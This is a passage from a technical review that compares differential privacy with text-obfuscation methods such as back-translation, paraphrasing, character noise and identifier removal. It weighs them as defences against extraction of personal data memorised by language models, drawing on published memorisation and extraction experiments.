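This is weak evidence of danger to ordinary users, whose emails don't appear 100 times alongside near-copies that help the attack. The experiment also used true labels. Randomised labels would probably weaken the attack, which relies on the link between text and label, but label DP doesn't guarantee this.

A generative model has no separation between inputs and labels. Each token is a label when the model predicts it and part of the input when the model predicts the next one, so no part of the text can be treated as public.

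If a developer randomised every token, using a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and ε = 2 per token, about one token in 6,800 would stay unchanged. Keeping 90% of the tokens unchanged would require an ε of about 13 per token. Privacy losses add up, so the total ε for a document of a thousand tokens would be about 13,000.

### The epsilon of ordinary character noise

An alphabet has far fewer values than a vocabulary, so character noise looks more promising. One common kind is already a form of randomised response. Suppose a developer replaces 5% of letters, chosen at random, with one of the other 25 letters, each equally likely. A letter stays as it is with probability 0.95 and becomes any particular other letter with probability 0.05/25, or 0.002. The guarantee for one letter is therefore

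ε = ln(0.95 / 0.002) = ln 475 ≈ 6.2

Two ten-letter names can differ in every letter, so ε for the whole name is ten times the per-letter value, or about 62. The factor e^62 is about 10^27, while there are about 10^14 possible strings of that length. An ε of 62 therefore does not rule out an attacker recovering even a completely random ten-letter string with near certainty.

The noise gives little protection in practice either. It leaves a ten-letter name unchanged 60% of the time. If the name appears five times with fresh noise each time, an attacker who takes the most common letter in each position recovers the whole name about 99.9% of the time.

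More noise would give a stronger guarantee but make the text unreadable. To achieve ε = 8 for a ten-letter name, the developer would have to replace 92% of its letters. Even then, the guarantee would apply only between names of the same length, because substitution doesn't change a name's length. It would not cover telephone or account numbers unless the noise also changed digits.

### Alterations with no finite epsilon

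Realistic typing errors are worse than uniform noise by this standard. Suppose the developer changes 5% of letters, but only to a neighbouring key on the keyboard. An "s" then stays "s" with probability 0.95, while a "p" never becomes "s", because the two keys are far apart. For the output "s", the DP inequality reads

0.95 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ

No value of ε helps, because e^ε multiplies a probability of zero. The inequality holds only if δ is at least 0.95, which would allow the guarantee to fail almost every time. An attacker who sees an "s" can rule out "p" with certainty, which DP forbids.

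The same argument applies to back-translation when the translation software is deterministic. Suppose "Jane Doe has asthma" and "Jane Doe has diabetes" come back as two different sentences. The first has probability 1 if the original said asthma and 0 if it said diabetes, so the inequality becomes 1 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ. Only δ = 1 satisfies it, and every procedure satisfies DP with δ = 1. Gaikwad uses this argument against a system that decides by a fixed rule whether to send a user's query to a remote model. If the decision depends on the private content, the system does not satisfy DP for any finite ε.

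A deterministic alteration can hide a secret perfectly if its output doesn't depend on that secret. For example, if software replaces every name with the same placeholder, the placeholder reveals nothing about which name was there. But any name the software fails to detect passes through unchanged.

Without a finite ε, a developer who trains a model on back-translated text has no privacy guarantee for the model and has to measure its leakage instead. The model may not leak, because training discards a great deal of detail and the rewording may have removed the secret. Software that picks its wording at random can have a finite ε, and some researchers have built DP methods for rewriting whole texts this way.

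### Randomised characters in prompts

*Protecting User Prompts via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (Batan Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues, 2026) uses much heavier character noise for a different purpose. The user wants a language model on someone else's server to summarise a document, and the attacker is whoever runs that server. Before sending the prompt, the user's device applies randomised response to every character except spaces, with K = 94 printable characters. The remote model then corrects the text as well as it can and summarises it. The method relies on the fact that a model can often work out a garbled common word from its context, but context gives little information about the spelling of an unusual surname.

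The team tested this on 1,304 medical records and 10,000 Enron emails, with GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.1 8B as the remote models. For the medical records and GPT-4o mini they report these recovery rates, shown here beside the share of characters that the formula leaves unchanged:

| ε per character | Characters unchanged | Ordinary words recovered | Sensitive words recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37% | 4.7% | 0.01% |
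| 5 | 61% | 42.9% | 6.0% |
| 5.5 | 72% | 70.0% | 17.9% |
| 6 | 81% | 83.1% | 33.9% |
| 8 | 97% | 95.4% | 85.3% |

They recommend ε = 5.5 for GPT-4o mini and 6 for Llama. At 5.5, the summaries were still about 80% similar in meaning to summaries of the original records, by a standard measure. Full names were harder to recover than single names, and streets were harder than cities.

The gap between ordinary and sensitive words is real and useful, but DP does not guarantee it. A six-letter surname at ε = 5.5 per character has a total ε of 33, which on its own would permit near-certain recovery. It is more informative to calculate what this particular noise does to random characters. A random six-character string comes through intact about 14% of the time, and the sensitive words did only slightly worse than Batan Arachchige and colleagues' similar estimate for random words of the same length.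 Surnames are not random strings, however, and the team acknowledges that an attacker with a list of patients could match the garbled names against it.

These experiments measure what someone can recover from a prompt. They do not involve training a model on the noised text or trying to extract data from that model. The guarantee would carry over to such a model, because training on the noised text is post-processing, but it would still weaken with length, since each additional character adds 5.5 to a document's total ε. The model would also have to learn from text in which more than a quarter of the characters were wrong.

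### Word replacement and metric differential privacy

Replacing whole words keeps the text readable, provided that the replacements resemble the originals. Most methods of this kind rely on metric differential privacy, a relaxed definition in which the limit depends on the distance d between two words:

Pr[M(w) = z] ≤ e^(ε × d(w, w′)) × Pr[M(w′) = z]

Here M is the replacement procedure, w and w′ are two possible original words, and z is the output word. If every pair of words were at distance 1, this would be ordinary ε-DP for a single word. In practice the distance usually comes from embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words used in similar ways lie close together.

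*1-Diffractor* (Meisenbacher, Chevli and Matthes, 2024) arranges the whole vocabulary in a single line. The line starts with a random word, and each word is followed by the nearest unused word in the embedding. The distance between two words is the number of places between them. To replace a word, the program moves a random number of places along the line, with short moves more likely than long ones. At ε = 0.5, a word stays the same 24% of the time and is replaced by each adjacent word 15% of the time.

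Suppose "asthma" is next to "bronchitis" on the line and 100 places from "schizophrenia". At ε = 0.5, any output is at most about 1.65 times as likely to come from asthma as from bronchitis, so an attacker can hardly tell them apart. The permitted factor between asthma and schizophrenia is e^50, or about 5 × 10^21, which is no protection. The method hides which lung disease the patient has, but may reveal that it is a lung disease and not a mental illness.

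*STAMP* (2026) presents this dependence on distance as well suited to language because it makes similar words the hardest to tell apart. That is reasonable if the secret is a person's choice among near-synonyms, but it is a poor fit if the general topic is sensitive. Embeddings with a fixed vocabulary are also unlikely to contain a private account number, so the developer needs another rule for such numbers.

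An ε for metric DP means little unless the reader knows how distance was measured. Doubling every distance would halve the reported ε without changing any replacements, so *Differentially Private GraphRAG* (2026) requires authors to state the metric and its scale along with ε. Readers also can't compare this ε with the ε of DP-SGD, which covers a whole training record and doesn't depend on how similar two records are.

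The guarantee also weakens with length, because the distances add up across a sentence. If two 20-word sentences differ by an average of 100 places per word, the exponent at ε = 0.5 is 1,000. Meisenbacher and colleagues note that their guarantee applies only between sentences with the same number of words, so the output reveals the original's length. *A Systematic Exploration of Text Decomposition and Budget Distribution* (2026) stresses that word-level methods can be compared fairly only if each has the same total ε for the document. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (2025) warns of the dangers of using word-level methods to protect whole documents.

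Batan Arachchige and colleagues compared their character noise with an earlier word-replacement method. They matched the two methods by how many sensitive words the remote model recovered, not by ε. At similar levels of protection, character noise generally produced summaries closer to the originals. Their explanation is that a model can often repair a misspelt word, whereas a wrong but correctly spelt word changes the meaning and is harder to correct.

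## The case for obfuscating the text instead

Supporters of text obfuscation accept that they have no proof of privacy. They argue that a developer who doesn't need a finite ε can alter the text in ways that keep it fluent and accurate while protecting people well enough against real attackers. The methods they propose remove very different things from a record.

### How the methods work

Back-translation began as a way to disguise authors, whose habits of vocabulary and grammar can give them away. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023) traces the idea to Rao and Rohatgi, who proposed in 2000 to translate a document into another language and back. If X is an English text and L is the intermediate language, the altered text is

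X′ = translate(L → English) of translate(English → L) of X

Adelani, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Preventing Author Profiling through Zero-Shot Multilingual Back-Translation*, compared six intermediate languages for back-translation (translating a text into another language and back). The message "thank u papi", in which "papi" suggests a Latino author, came back from Chinese as "Thank you dad" but from French as "thank you papi". On messages labelled by the author's race, translation through Chinese lowered a race classifier's F1 score (a measure of accuracy, with 100 as perfect) from 88.8 to 66.7. A sentiment classifier's score fell only from 75.1 to 71.7. The team acknowledges that translation preserves revealing content, such as the phrase "me and my husband".

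Paraphrasing with a language model gives developers more control, because they can say what to preserve. Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, told a model to paraphrase clinical records while "preserving every medical fact". A model can also reorder and merge sentences, so its paraphrase usually shares fewer word sequences with the original than a back-translation does.

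Character noise changes, adds or deletes letters. In *Text Data Augmentation Made Simple By Leveraging NLP Cloud APIs*, Coulombe (2018) considers light noise harmless to meaning and heavy noise destructive. He used noisy copies to enlarge a small set of film reviews, not to protect privacy. They raised a simple network's accuracy at classifying reviews as good or bad from 74.7% to 83.1%, and back-translated copies helped almost as much. Models evidently learn well from slightly damaged text. This is useful for training but risky for privacy, since a model that learns to read through misspellings may also learn the correct form of a misspelled name. The ε of such light noise is far too large to rule that out.

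Removing identifiers relies on software that finds names, numbers and addresses. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi et al., 2026) describes a free model that does this and is small enough to run on a laptop. In a single pass, it labels each token as either background or part of one of eight kinds of identifier: people's names, addresses, email addresses, telephone numbers, private web addresses, identifying dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. None of these categories covers diagnoses or drugs. A second step picks the most plausible sequence of labels for the whole text, which makes the software less likely to redact only part of a telephone number. The software then replaces each identifier with a placeholder.

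On a large synthetic benchmark with corrected labels, the filter found 98.1% of the identifying tokens, and 96.8% of the tokens it flagged were in fact identifying. On a set of synthetic medical consultations and legal questions, it found only 79.5%, partly because the account numbers had unusual formats. After fine-tuning on a tenth of that dataset's training examples, it found 96%.

Zhao and colleagues also tested what they call privacy-aware rewriting. They instructed the model to replace any detail rare enough to help identify the patient with a plausible fictional one, and to leave common clinical information unchanged. The developer doesn't have to list the kinds of detail in advance, but depends on the model to pick out the rare ones.

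### One record through all five

Consider this invented record:

> Jane Doe, born 14 March 1986, patient number 4471902, has asthma. She caught anthrax in May from a goatskin drum.

The following versions illustrate what each method typically does and are not the output of particular software. The character noise replaces about 5% of letters and leaves digits unchanged.

- Back-translation: Jane Doe, born on March 14, 1986, patient number 4471902, suffers from asthma. In May she contracted anthrax from a goatskin drum.
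- Paraphrase: Patient 4471902 is Jane Doe (date of birth 14 March 1986), an asthmatic. A drum made of goatskin gave her anthrax in May.
- Character noise: Jane Doe, born 14 Marcq 1986, patient nuwber 4471902, has asthma. She caught anthrvx in May from a goatskiu drum.
- Removal of identifiers: NAME, born DATE, patient number NUMBER, has asthma. She caught anthrax in May from a goatskin drum.
- Privacy-aware rewriting: Maria Webb, born 2 June 1984, patient number 5820316, has asthma. She caught pneumonia in May after a cold.

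| | Exact wording | Name | Numbers | Rare fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | Changes | Stays | Stay | Stays |
| Paraphrase | Changes | Stays | Stay | Stays |
| Character noise | A few letters change | Stays intact about 70% of the time | Stay | Stays, sometimes misspelt |
| Removal of identifiers | Stays, apart from the gaps | Goes, if detected | Go, if detected | Stays |
| Privacy-aware rewriting | Changes in places | Changes | Change | Changes, if the model recognises it as rare |

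Real outputs follow much the same pattern. Zhao and colleagues invented 100 patients and gave each a made-up drug as a canary. In the case they print in full, the Privacy Filter removed the patient's name, address and social security number. It left the drug and her date of birth, although identifying dates are one of the categories it is meant to remove. A plain paraphrase by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 kept everything, including the social security number. With the privacy-aware instruction, GPT-5.5 gave her a new identity, and most of its 64 rewrites of the record omitted the drug.

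### Checking, sharing and ordinary training

The best argument for obfuscation is that a model can't learn a secret from text that doesn't contain it. DP-SGD limits how much a model learns from Jane Doe's patient number, but if the number is deleted from the text before training, no attacker can extract it, however many passes the training makes. If the altered text contains no secrets, a developer can train any number of models on it without tracking cumulative privacy loss.

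People can also read the altered text. Before training begins, a hospital can search it for every name and number in the original files, and a privacy officer can check it without knowing what ε means. The hospital can also share the cleaned records with a university, whereas DP-SGD protects only the trained model and leaves the training records as sensitive as before.

A language model can do some of the checking. Zhao and colleagues had one compare original records with their rewrites and score the privacy of each set. They then trained models on the rewrites and measured how strongly each model had memorised the canaries. The two rankings agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The privacy scores can therefore help in choosing between rewriting models, but they don't establish that the best of them is safe. The rewrites that the judge rated highest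 for quality tended to produce worse models, so it was a bad guide to usefulness.

After altering the text, the developer can train the model as usual, without implementing DP-SGD or using its very large batches. Zhao and colleagues used batches of 4 for ordinary fine-tuning and about 512 for DP-SGD. The developer can even use a commercial fine-tuning service without asking the provider to change anything.

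The extra work comes before training, when a language model has to rewrite every record. If that model runs on another company's server, the developer must send the unprotected records there. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues, 2026) calls this a fundamental contradiction and designs rewriting instructions for models that an organisation can run itself. The Privacy Filter also avoids the problem because an organisation can run it on its own machines.

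### Readable text and garbled text

Defenders also point out that DP noise can distort medical text so badly that no one could train a reliable medical model on it. *DP-IPI* (Baroud, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026) shows an invented hospital note before and after a method that replaces every word under DP, with ε = 25 per token. In the altered note, the patient's wife, a librarian, becomes a husband who is "primarily breastfeeding as the head tutor". The patient's high blood pressure becomes diabetes in one place, his hepatitis C becomes "Hiv C", and the tightness in his chest becomes neck pain.

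This is a strong argument against adding DP noise to the words themselves, but it doesn't apply to DP-SGD, which trains on the original, readable notes. Supporters of obfuscation sometimes fail to distinguish between the two methods.

Fluent text can also be wrong. When Zhao and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, for privacy-aware rewriting, it added an ectopic pregnancy and atrial fibrillation that were not in their fictional patient's record. GPT-5.5 did better but changed her heart bypass to a less invasive procedure. Some such changes are intentional, because an unusual medical history can identify someone. But a reader who would notice "Hiv C" at once may never notice a plausible wrong diagnosis.

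### Rewriting with and without noise

The most direct test of what noise costs comes from Meisenbacher, Chevli and Matthes (2025), in *On the Impact of Noise in Differentially Private Text Rewriting*. They built a rewriting method called PrivFill, which works through a document one sentence at a time:

1. Replace the sentence with a blank, leaving the rest of the original document in place.
2. Have a language model write a new sentence to fill the blank.
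3. Repeat for every sentence, then join the new sentences together.

Unlike a paraphrasing model, the PrivFill model is never given the sentence it replaces. In Jane Doe's record, it would have to generate the second sentence from the first, and it would be very unlikely to mention anthrax. But if her name appeared in several sentences, the model could copy it from one into the replacement for another. The new sentences are also largely made up. In one example, a review praising glasses from Belgium no longer mentioned Belgium.

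The DP version differs only in how the model picks each token. It limits the model's next-token scores to a fixed range, then draws a token at random, favouring high scores. A smaller ε makes the draw more random. The reported ε covers a single generated token, not the whole text.

Meisenbacher and colleagues measured usefulness by training classifiers on the rewritten texts, for instance to identify the topic of a BBC news article or the category of a scientific abstract. To measure privacy, they trained an attacking classifier to tell which of 10 people wrote a Yelp review, or which of 28 Enron employees wrote an email. The attacker trained on rewritten texts, so it could learn whatever traces of the author the rewriting left behind. These are the F1 scores for the same underlying model with and without noise:

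| | News topic | Abstract category | Yelp author identified | Enron author identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 98.5 | 46.6 | 96.3 | 45.9 |
| PrivFill, no noise | 98.2 | 42.2 | 67.1 | 18.3 |
| PrivFill, ε = 2 per token | 96.6 | 34.7 | 61.0 | 11.5 |
| PrivFill, ε = 1.33 per token | 90.0 | 31.5 | 35.8 | 8.2 |

Rewriting without noise kept nearly all of the text's usefulness on these two tasks and removed much of what identified the author. On a third task, judging whether one text follows from another, the score fell from 86.9 to 73.4. An older DP method at ε = 1,000 per document scored higher, at 76.5.

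Adding noise at ε = 2 protected the Yelp authors only slightly better than using no noise, and it did much more damage to the text. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, was 27–45 without noise, about the same as for the originals. It rose to 309–496 at ε = 2 and to several thousand at ε = 1.33. The strictest setting protected authors far better, but its output was close to gibberish.

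Meisenbacher and colleagues reasonably conclude from this that rewriting without noise is more useful but less private than rewriting with noise. They add that a DP method with a very large ε offers DP "in name" only and gives up usefulness for little in return.

An earlier case study gives less support to rewriting without noise. *Thinking Outside of the Differential Privacy Box* (Meisenbacher and Matthes, 2024) used a small language model to paraphrase blog posts with and without DP. The version without DP chose each token from the few most likely ones. The attacker's score for identifying authors was 66.5 on the original posts. The most faithful paraphrases without DP cut it to 49.9, slightly lower than the 52.8 for DP at ε = 100, which kept about the same similarity to the originals. With DP at ε = 25, the score fell to 2.7, but the posts became almost unreadable.

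Meisenbacher and Matthes found that only the ε = 25 setting gained more privacy than it lost in similarity. None of the paraphrases without DP did. These paraphrases also read badly, with perplexities above 800 compared with 41 for the originals, so readability depends on a good rewriting model and not just on leaving out the noise. The ε values in this study and the PrivFill study aren't comparable because the researchers scaled the model's scores differently, so ε = 2 in the PrivFill study means the same amount of randomness as an ε of about 53 in this one.

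Both studies tested whether someone with the rewritten text could identify its author or guess a trait such as gender. Neither study involved training a generative model on the text and trying to extract a secret from it. They are good evidence about the downsides of adding noise, but only indirect evidence about extraction.

### Realistic attackers

Defenders of obfuscation argue that DP guards against an unrealistic attacker, one who may know or control all the other training data. A stranger typing questions into a chat window knows far less, and Luo and colleagues recovered contact details by name only at very low rates, which supports the point.

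Loiseau and colleagues also argue that formal guarantees are hard to apply to free text, because it is unclear what should count as one record and how much noise can be added without losing the meaning. They prefer to specify a plausible attacker and measure how often it succeeds. In one of their tests, a language model reads an anonymised biography and gets three guesses at the person's name. They see choosing how much privacy to trade for usefulness as a risk assessment that depends on the document, since medical reports and casual online comments, for example, face different attackers and have different uses.

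Organisations handle most security risks this way, and it is reasonable if the attacker in the test is at least as capable as the real one. That is harder to ensure for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw it when attacks improve. Loiseau and colleagues themselves warn that language models can already re-identify people from carefully anonymised text.

### What the defenders have to show

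To replace DP against extraction, an obfuscation method must remove the secret itself, not just the words around it. Much of the evidence for rewriting concerns a different goal. *Making Translators Privacy-aware on the User's Side* (2023) points out that many text-privacy methods protect the author and deliberately keep the content intact, but the content is what an extraction attacker wants. A back-translation that changed Jane Doe's anthrax to pneumonia would protect her, but the usual quality measures would count it as a mistranslation. Zhao and colleagues found less leakage after plain paraphrasing than after ordinary training, so rewording may help even when the secret stays in the text, but defenders of obfuscation need to explain why and how reliably.

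The method must also work for the most exposed records, and a good average doesn't show that it does. A filter that finds 98.1% of identifying tokens misses about 19,000 in every million, and the misses are unlikely to be random. De Bourcy and colleagues report that their filter tends to miss uncommon names, regional naming conventions and unfamiliar password formats, among other things. Models also tend to memorise rare strings like these. The team describes the filter as one layer of protection, not a guarantee of anonymity, and recommends human review for medical records.

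Rare facts are even harder to find. Baroud and colleagues trained a model to detect indirect identifiers in hospital notes, such as a patient's job, family or hobbies. It found 94% of them overall, mostly references to times and medical facilities, but only 37% of the 30 circumstantial details in the test set. The goatskin drum is a detail of this kind. A hospital has a list of its patients' names and numbers, so it can search its altered records for them, but it has no list of the facts that make each patient unusual.

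## Whether rewording removes what an attacker wants

Rewording a record usually keeps its facts, so whether it protects anyone depends on what the attacker wants. A newspaper that finds its article in a model's output cares about the wording, because copyright generally covers how facts are expressed, not the facts themselves. But a patient such as Jane Doe, whose record includes an anthrax diagnosis, wants the diagnosis itself kept private, and rewording would usually leave it in the record.

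Many memorisation tests look for matching wording because it is easy to count. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) gave an early warning against relying on this measure. The researchers built a filter that stops a model from reproducing training text word for word, much like an option in GitHub's coding assistant Copilot. The filtered models still produced slightly altered versions of the same passages. Obfuscation changes the training text rather than the model's output, but it could also remove the wording and leave the content.

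Rewording the training text should remove much of the danger if models mainly store strings of words, but little if they store facts independently of the wording. Good experimental evidence supports both views.

### Paraphrased biographies

The best evidence that facts survive rewording comes from *Hubble*, which planted biographies of fictional people in its models' training data. Each biography followed the same template and gave a nationality, birthplace, date of birth, university, occupation, email address and long random identifier. In the main models' training data, each planted biography appeared between 1 and 256 times in identical wording.

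For the paraphrase runs, the team trained two more models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. GPT-4.1 mini wrote a different paraphrase for every copy, so a biography with 16 copies had 16 wordings. A program rejected paraphrases that left out any of the person's details.

The team then tested attackers with different amounts of prior knowledge. In the easiest attack, the attacker knows the whole biography except for one fact, such as the university Dora Sloan attended, and checks which of about ten candidates the model gives the highest probability. This attack identified the correct fact 100% of the time against the 8-billion-parameter model trained on exact copies and 89% of the time against the one trained on paraphrases, compared with about 10% for random guessing.

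In the hardest attack, the attacker knows only the person's name and prompts the model with "Dora Sloan is an alumni of". Defenders of obfuscation consider this kind of attacker the most realistic. For biographies with many copies, the 8-billion-parameter model was more vulnerable to this attack when trained on paraphrases than when trained on exact copies.

*Hubble* proposes that varied wording gives a model a stronger memory of the meaning. In a fixed template, the university always follows the birthplace, so the model can learn to predict the university from the words just before it. When the wording varies, the person's name is probably the most reliable clue left. Results from the models trained on exact copies fit this explanation. When the attacker supplied only a name and nationality, most facts were harder to obtain the later they appeared in the biography.

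The risk depended on the size of the model and the form of the attack. The attack failed when the team asked the 1-billion-parameter paraphrase model to write out the missing fact instead of choosing it from a list. Choosing is much easier, and a real attacker seldom has a short list that includes the right email address. Some facts were also guessable, since even models that had never seen the biographies could sometimes infer a nationality from a name.

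The team also paraphrased questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Both models trained on the reworded questions with their answers, but scored no better than chance on the originals. This is weak evidence that rewording hides facts. The models had to pick one of four answer letters, and a letter is much less distinctive than an email address. The standard 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of text scored only 28%, when guessing gives 25%, so models of this kind could barely do the exam.

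Other *Hubble* results show that models do retain wording. The team took pairs of sentences with the same meaning, some made by back-translation, and planted one sentence from each pair in the training data. With as few as four copies of the planted sentence, the models began to prefer it to the other. This preference would help someone prove that a particular text was in the training data, but it doesn't show whether the model would reveal the fact that both sentences express.

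Rewording also fails to remove facts that a text only implies. The team planted chat logs under invented usernames, each written by someone playing a character, such as a dancer who hates country music. The training data never included the character descriptions. Given a description and ten usernames, the 8-billion-parameter model picked the right username at most 34% of the time, a rate it reached for chats that appeared 64 times. Given a username and ten descriptions, it did little better than chance.

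### How much an altered copy adds

The best evidence on the other side comes from research on near-copies. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) planted an invented 100-token passage ten times in each of 100 books, fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books, and then ran a membership inference attack on the passages.

The attack's AUC was 0.90 with ten exact copies and 0.59, not far above chance, with a single copy. The researchers then left one copy intact and replaced 32 tokens, about a third of the passage, in each of the other nine, which gave an AUC of 0.68. Replacing only four tokens per copy gave 0.87. Altered copies therefore reinforced the model's memory of the original, but heavily altered copies did so much less than exact ones.

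AUC is an awkward scale for comparing alterations, since ten times as many copies do not give ten times the AUC. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, therefore converted it into a number of exact copies. Suppose that one exact copy and nine altered ones give the same AUC as 6.4 exact copies. The nine altered copies have then done the work of 5.4 exact ones, so each is worth 5.4/9, or 0.6 of an exact copy. In general,

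value of an altered copy = (equivalent number of exact copies − 1) / (total copies − 1)

These are some of their results for GPT-Neo 1.3B:

| Change to each 100-token copy | Value in exact copies |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
| 10 tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.65 |
| 10 tokens replaced with random ones | 0.54 |
| Order reversed for 10% of token pairs | 0.53 |
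| 20 tokens replaced with random ones | 0.34 |
| 50 tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral 7B | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

Paraphrases keep a passage's meaning, but they added less to memorization than copies in which random tokens replaced 15% of the passage, which were worth 0.43. Using plausible replacements instead of random ones made only a small difference. The paraphrases that shared the most four-token sequences with the original added the most. Shilov and colleagues conclude that this kind of memory depends mainly on shared tokens and only slightly on shared meaning.

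Rewording also reduced extraction. The team gave the larger GPT-Neo 2.7B the first 50 tokens of a planted passage and compared its continuation with the real one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The average similarity was 0.34 after training on ten exact copies, 0.11 after training on one, and 0.12 after training on one exact copy plus nine with half their tokens changed. The nine altered copies therefore added almost nothing that an attacker could extract this way, which is a good result for obfuscation if a publisher wants to protect its wording.

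This is less reassuring for Jane Doe, because Shilov and colleagues measured memory of a whole passage and she needs protection for a few tokens within it. The *Hubble* paraphrases changed the surrounding words but had to keep every name, date and email address. If models retain the tokens that different versions share, they will retain those details. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to.

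Inserting unrelated text does not reliably break the connection between details either. When the team put ten random tokens after every 20 tokens of a passage, each copy was still worth 0.70 of an exact one. Scattering the same 20-token pieces separately through the training data reduced that value to 0.48, so the model evidently learned which pieces belonged together despite the noise between them. A name and a telephone number could likewise stay linked when a paraphraser rewrites the sentence between them.

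Neither study tested facts that appear in completely different words each time, such as "high blood pressure" in one version and "hypertension" in another. Shilov and colleagues' results suggest that such rewording would help, but their largest model had 2.7 billion parameters and they did not train any models from scratch. They also caution that larger models may remember meaning better, and the name-only attacks on *Hubble*'s larger model give some support to that concern.

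### Noising each copy separately

A private detail often appears in several documents. For example, an account number may be in ten emails because each reply quotes the one before. If a developer adds fresh noise to each email, the model may reconstruct the number during training, much as an attacker can reconstruct a noised name from several copies.

Suppose the noise replaces a third of the tokens at random. Each token of the account number then survives in about seven of the ten emails, while the wrong replacements mostly differ from one another. Training favours the most frequent continuation, which is still the correct token. A five-token number also has about a 76% chance of surviving whole in at least one email.

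This calculation is rough because the noise also damages the words before the number. But Shilov and colleagues found that altered copies had similar value whether the replacements fell in the same positions every time or in different ones, so the model could combine fragments that overlapped in different ways. Zhao and colleagues likewise found no clear advantage in training once on each of five independent rewrites of a record over training five times on a single rewrite.

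A developer would do better to replace every copy of an account number with the same false one, so that the repeated value is wrong. Misspelling a name the same way each time is not enough, because anyone who extracts "Jane Dpe" can guess the original. Consistent replacement also depends on finding every copy, including those that use a nickname or put spaces in the number.

Missing a single copy could be a serious mistake. The 2024 experiment by Shilov and colleagues is a fair model of it, since one copy was always left intact. The AUC was 0.59 with that exact copy alone and rose to 0.68 when nine heavily altered copies were added. A developer who obfuscates nine copies of an email but overlooks the tenth is therefore worse off than one who deletes the nine.

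Deduplication software does not reliably remove altered copies. Shilov and colleagues studied SlimPajama, a large web dataset whose makers had already removed near-identical documents. They looked at passages with about 1,000 exact copies and found that each had roughly 4,000 more copies within 14 token edits. Many came from templates, such as Wikipedia articles on French villages that differ in little except the village's name. Hospital forms and automated emails are similarly repetitive, though private letters rarely are. Cooper and colleagues count near-copies as part of the training data when they measure extraction, because the model was trained on their content.

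### Prompts in another language

In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) changed the attacker's prompt instead of the training text. They took 200-token passages that preceded a Twitter handle, email address or phone number on English web pages. They had a language model translate the passages into French, German, Italian and Spanish, then tested whether seven models of 1 to 7 billion parameters would still output the personal detail that followed the original passage.

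Here are the numbers of correct details for two of the models. Llama 3.2 3B is multilingual, and GPT-J 6B learned mainly from English.

| | Llama, English prompt | Llama, Italian prompt | GPT-J, English prompt | GPT-J, Italian prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter handles (9,005 prompts) | 548 | 501 | 1,020 | 450 |
| Email addresses (4,695) | 329 | 192 | 726 | 114 |
| Phone numbers (3,000) | 388 | 103 | 495 | 16 |

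An attacker therefore doesn't always need the original wording, particularly if the model is multilingual. The team searched the web for a sample of 600 translated passages and found no exact matches, so the translations were probably not in the models' training data. Llama's developers have not published its training data, so the team could only infer that it included the English originals.

The figures for handles and email addresses probably overstate the leakage, because the translations keep people's names and a model can guess some handles and addresses from those. Luo and colleagues found the same problem with email addresses. Phone numbers are much harder to guess, and far fewer leaked through translated prompts. Llama still produced 103 phone numbers from Italian prompts, just over a quarter of its English total.

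Free paraphrasing hindered the attack much more than faithful translation did. When Nazare and colleagues reworded the English prompts, changing the sentence structure and the order of names, the models output a quarter to a third as many handles and email addresses. With paraphrases in another language, they output about a tenth as many.

Obfuscation would reverse the mismatch by altering the training text, while the prompt might keep the original wording. If the effect is similar, free paraphrasing should protect a record better than back-translation, which tends to keep the order of the details. But Nazare and colleagues made only one attempt per prompt, always taking the model's most likely answer. An attacker could try many wordings, one of which might come close to the version used in training.

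### The missing test of back-translation and character noise

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a language model on back-translated or character-noised text and then tries to extract secrets from it. The closest substitutes are the experiments on paraphrases and replaced tokens, which allow some cautious predictions.

Back-translation usually keeps names, numbers and email addresses intact, as the *Hubble* paraphrases did. It would probably make the original sentences harder to recover, but an attacker could still obtain many of the details, especially from a large model and for records with many copies. Details that the translation garbles would be safer.

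Character noise damages the words around a secret and often the secret itself. If 5% of letters change, about 23% of five-letter words will contain an error. If each misspelt word acted like a random replacement, a noised copy would contribute roughly a third as much to memorization as an exact copy. The true figure could be higher or lower, because a misspelling keeps most of a word's letters but can also split it into unfamiliar tokens.

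A proper test would plant the same invented secrets in an original, a back-translated and a noised dataset, and alter every copy in the last two, since an intact copy could distort the result. It should attack each model with the original wording, the altered wording and the name alone, because *Hubble* found that a change that weakens one attack can strengthen another. It should also count an answer as a leak if it reveals the secret in any wording or with a small misspelling.

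## Obfuscation and private training tested side by side

Few researchers have tested obfuscation and differential privacy on the same records with the same attack. Zhao and colleagues did so in October 2026, using a planted secret that some methods remove from the text and others leave in. A 2019 experiment also tested back-translation and differential privacy, but against membership inference instead of extraction.

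### One set of patients and six ways to train

Zhao and colleagues generated 5,000 patient records with Synthea, a program that simulates medical histories, and added their 100 canary patients, each with a made-up drug such as "Velfazvastatin". They split the canaries into five groups of 20 and included each group's records between 1 and 64 times in the training data.

The team fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3.5-4B-Base and gpt-oss-20b, in six ways. Direct fine-tuning used the original records with no protection. Three methods changed the text before training: removing identifiers with OpenAI's Privacy Filter, plain paraphrasing, and privacy-aware rewriting, which replaces rare details with fictional ones. The last two, Goldfish loss and DP-SGD with ε = 8, used the original records but changed the training. The rewriting models handled each copy of a repeated record separately, so a patient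 whose record appeared 64 times had 64 rewrites.

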